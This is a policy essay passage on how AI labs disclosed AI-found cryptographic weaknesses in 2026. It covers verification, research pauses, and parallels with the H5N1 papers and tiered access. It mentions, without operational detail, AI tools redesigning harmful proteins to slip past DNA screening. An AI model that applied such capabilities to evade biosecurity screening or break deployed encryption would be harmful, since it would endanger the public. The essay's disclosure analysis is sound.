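Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, so rivals can also infer that the discoveries were less likely to be luck. The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, though. If they found different ones, that is better evidence that many exist than that any particular one is easy to find. The companies could have kept rivals from learning that two laboratories were involved by letting the government announce the discoveries without naming the companies or saying how many there were. But the Financial Times had already named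 both, and silence would have left people wondering whether the standards they were adopting were safe.

The announcements did bring migration forward. Under an executive order from June, US agencies had until 2035 to finish, with deadlines for the most important systems in 2030 and 2031. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mozilla all sped up their plans after the warning, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report. Suppliers of national security systems were also under pressure from an existing NSA deadline of 1 January, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Some of the work was already well advanced, with ML-KEM protecting about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, one of the largest internet infrastructure companies.

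I think the agencies should have published the main facts of the 5 December statement on 2 December. Saying then that the post-quantum standards were unaffected would have spared defenders three days of doubt about the remedy. It would have revealed little to rivals, because the advice to adopt those standards already implied this.

### What the public can't check

Nobody outside a small circle can confirm that the weaknesses exist. The best evidence is a statement by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His agency has the expertise to judge, but it learned of the discovery from the NSA and belongs to the codebreaking agency GCHQ. The companies' behaviour is also evidence, because replacing their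 cryptography so quickly will be expensive.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian complains that the government won't tell the public which encryption is weak and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. He wants cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to discuss them. He also wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government, partly because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones.

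Some claims about cryptography are easy to check. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone with the code for a complete attack can run it and see whether it recovers a secret key. Checking a subtler result, such as a modest speed-up, takes much more work, and even a computer-checked proof helps only if its formal statement expresses the right claim.

A company could demonstrate an attack without publishing the code. If outsiders made a new key and the company recovered it, they would know the attack was real. The company could also use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. But either demonstration would have to name the cipher. If the company said only that it could break "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", nobody could verify the claim, and the public would have to trust the company.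 An independent group like CIRG could check the attack in private and publish only its verdict.

### Whether to stop looking

Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, defended continued research the day before the companies made their statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports responsible disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but distinguishes being careful about publishing discoveries from slowing research. She argues that mathematics doesn't stop at national borders and that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. She also thinks people should trust a cipher because it has survived attack. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

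According to Reuters' sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request, and Anthropic's work had been paused since October. VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied. Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work, reviewing significant findings first, and limiting what customers could do with commercial models. Officials feared that China might steal the results.

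An example shows when such a pause could help. Suppose replacing a cipher takes ten months, and foreign researchers will break it in a year. An American laboratory would break it in three months, with a 20% chance that spies steal the attack at once. If nobody has warned defenders yet, the laboratory's work lets them start replacing the cipher in month 3 and finish in month 13. They are exposed for one month if nobody steals the attack and ten months if someone does, or 2.8 months on average. Without the laboratory's work, they would start in month 12 at the earliest and be exposed for at least ten months.

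If a general warning has already started the replacement, defenders will finish in month 10, before the foreign researchers succeed. The laboratory's work then adds only a 20% chance of seven months' exposure, or 1.4 months on average. So a pause makes more sense after a public warning than before one. The US government used the opposite order, with a pause at Anthropic in October and a public warning in December.

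The example assumes that the replacement is sound, and Goldwasser's argument is strongest against that assumption. Defenders are moving to lattice-based standards they hope will last for decades, and the same kind of research has just produced a new attack on them. Stopping that research would leave designers knowing less about the ciphers everyone is about to depend on.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, is more sympathetic to a pause and thinks governments can restrict this kind of mathematics in practice. He estimates that halting the top three laboratories' work on encryption gains between a few months and a year or two. Their models keep improving during the pause, so any laboratory that resumed the work would quickly break ciphers. The drawback of the delay is not knowing which ciphers will fail or when. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail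 because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of Reuters' sources similarly noted that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind, and that Anthropic's pause had already lasted nearly two months.

It is too early to know whether the announcements helped rivals. Anyone who began searching on 2 December has had only days, and a foreign intelligence agency that succeeded would keep it secret. Rivals also had reason to look before then. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that AI might break the mathematics behind public-key encryption. If another developer reports similar weaknesses next year, the report alone won't show whether the warning prompted the search.

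### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists had a similar dispute 15 years earlier over details that some defenders needed. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

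The US government, which had funded the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, and the final decision belonged to the authors and journals. The journals held the papers while officials tried to find a way to share the full versions with scientists and health agencies that had a legitimate need for them.

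No such arrangement existed, and officials couldn't set one up quickly. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and American export and freedom-of-information laws made it harder to share the details selectively. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Some participants argued that health agencies needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

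The advisory board reversed its position at the end of March. After reading revised papers and hearing more about the risks and benefits, it unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised papers made clearer that the viruses were less deadly in ferrets than early reports had suggested. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

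The review came too late to keep the work's existence secret, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011. The dispute then publicized them worldwide for months while officials argued about the details. A funder can avoid much of this by deciding before an experiment starts what the researchers will publish and who will receive the rest. The delay did have some benefit, since flu researchers paused similar experiments for about a year and the US government introduced a new policy for reviewing such research.

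The bird flu case also shows that defenders sometimes need the same information an attacker would want. A bank can replace a weak cipher without understanding the attack, but someone monitoring flu viruses has to know which changes to look for. Redaction was reasonable only if the people who needed the missing details could still get them, and in 2012 they couldn't.

### AI-designed proteins and tiered access

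In October 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues. The study had the kind of arrangement officials lacked in 2012. It tested whether AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA companies' screening software missed them. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. The software missed many of the redesigned versions.

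The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, began the project in 2023. Before publishing, they told the makers of the screening software, other biosecurity specialists and US officials about the weakness. The makers then updated the software, which caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The public learned of the weakness after these repairs, about two years after the project began.

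The published paper explains the problem and the results. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the most sensitive data and methods. Scientists who want them must state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of experts reviews each request, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use it. The restrictions can be relaxed if the material becomes less sensitive. Microsoft provided money to keep the system running. The editors of *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of publishing all the data.

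Tiered access lets independent scientists check the results without giving the data to everyone. It can't prevent an approved user from leaking the data, and a committee may turn away a good researcher whose institution it doesn't know. Anyone interested could also learn from the publication that AI could help evade screening. About 3% of the most worrying designs still got through, and some DNA companies may not have installed the updates or may not screen orders at all.

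The researchers could wait for repairs because only a few organisations make screening software, and the researchers could brief them all in private. The wait also helped rivals less than it would in AI development, since nobody was racing to evade DNA screening. Anthropic and OpenAI had neither advantage. Millions of organisations use the affected cryptography, and they had to start replacing it before anyone could say the danger had passed.

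But the companies could still copy how IBBIS handles access. CIRG's members already include cryptographers from three continents, and a similar committee could examine the secret weaknesses, give access to others who need the details and tell the public whether the claims are sound. The NSA's proposed security clearances would make this much harder. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.
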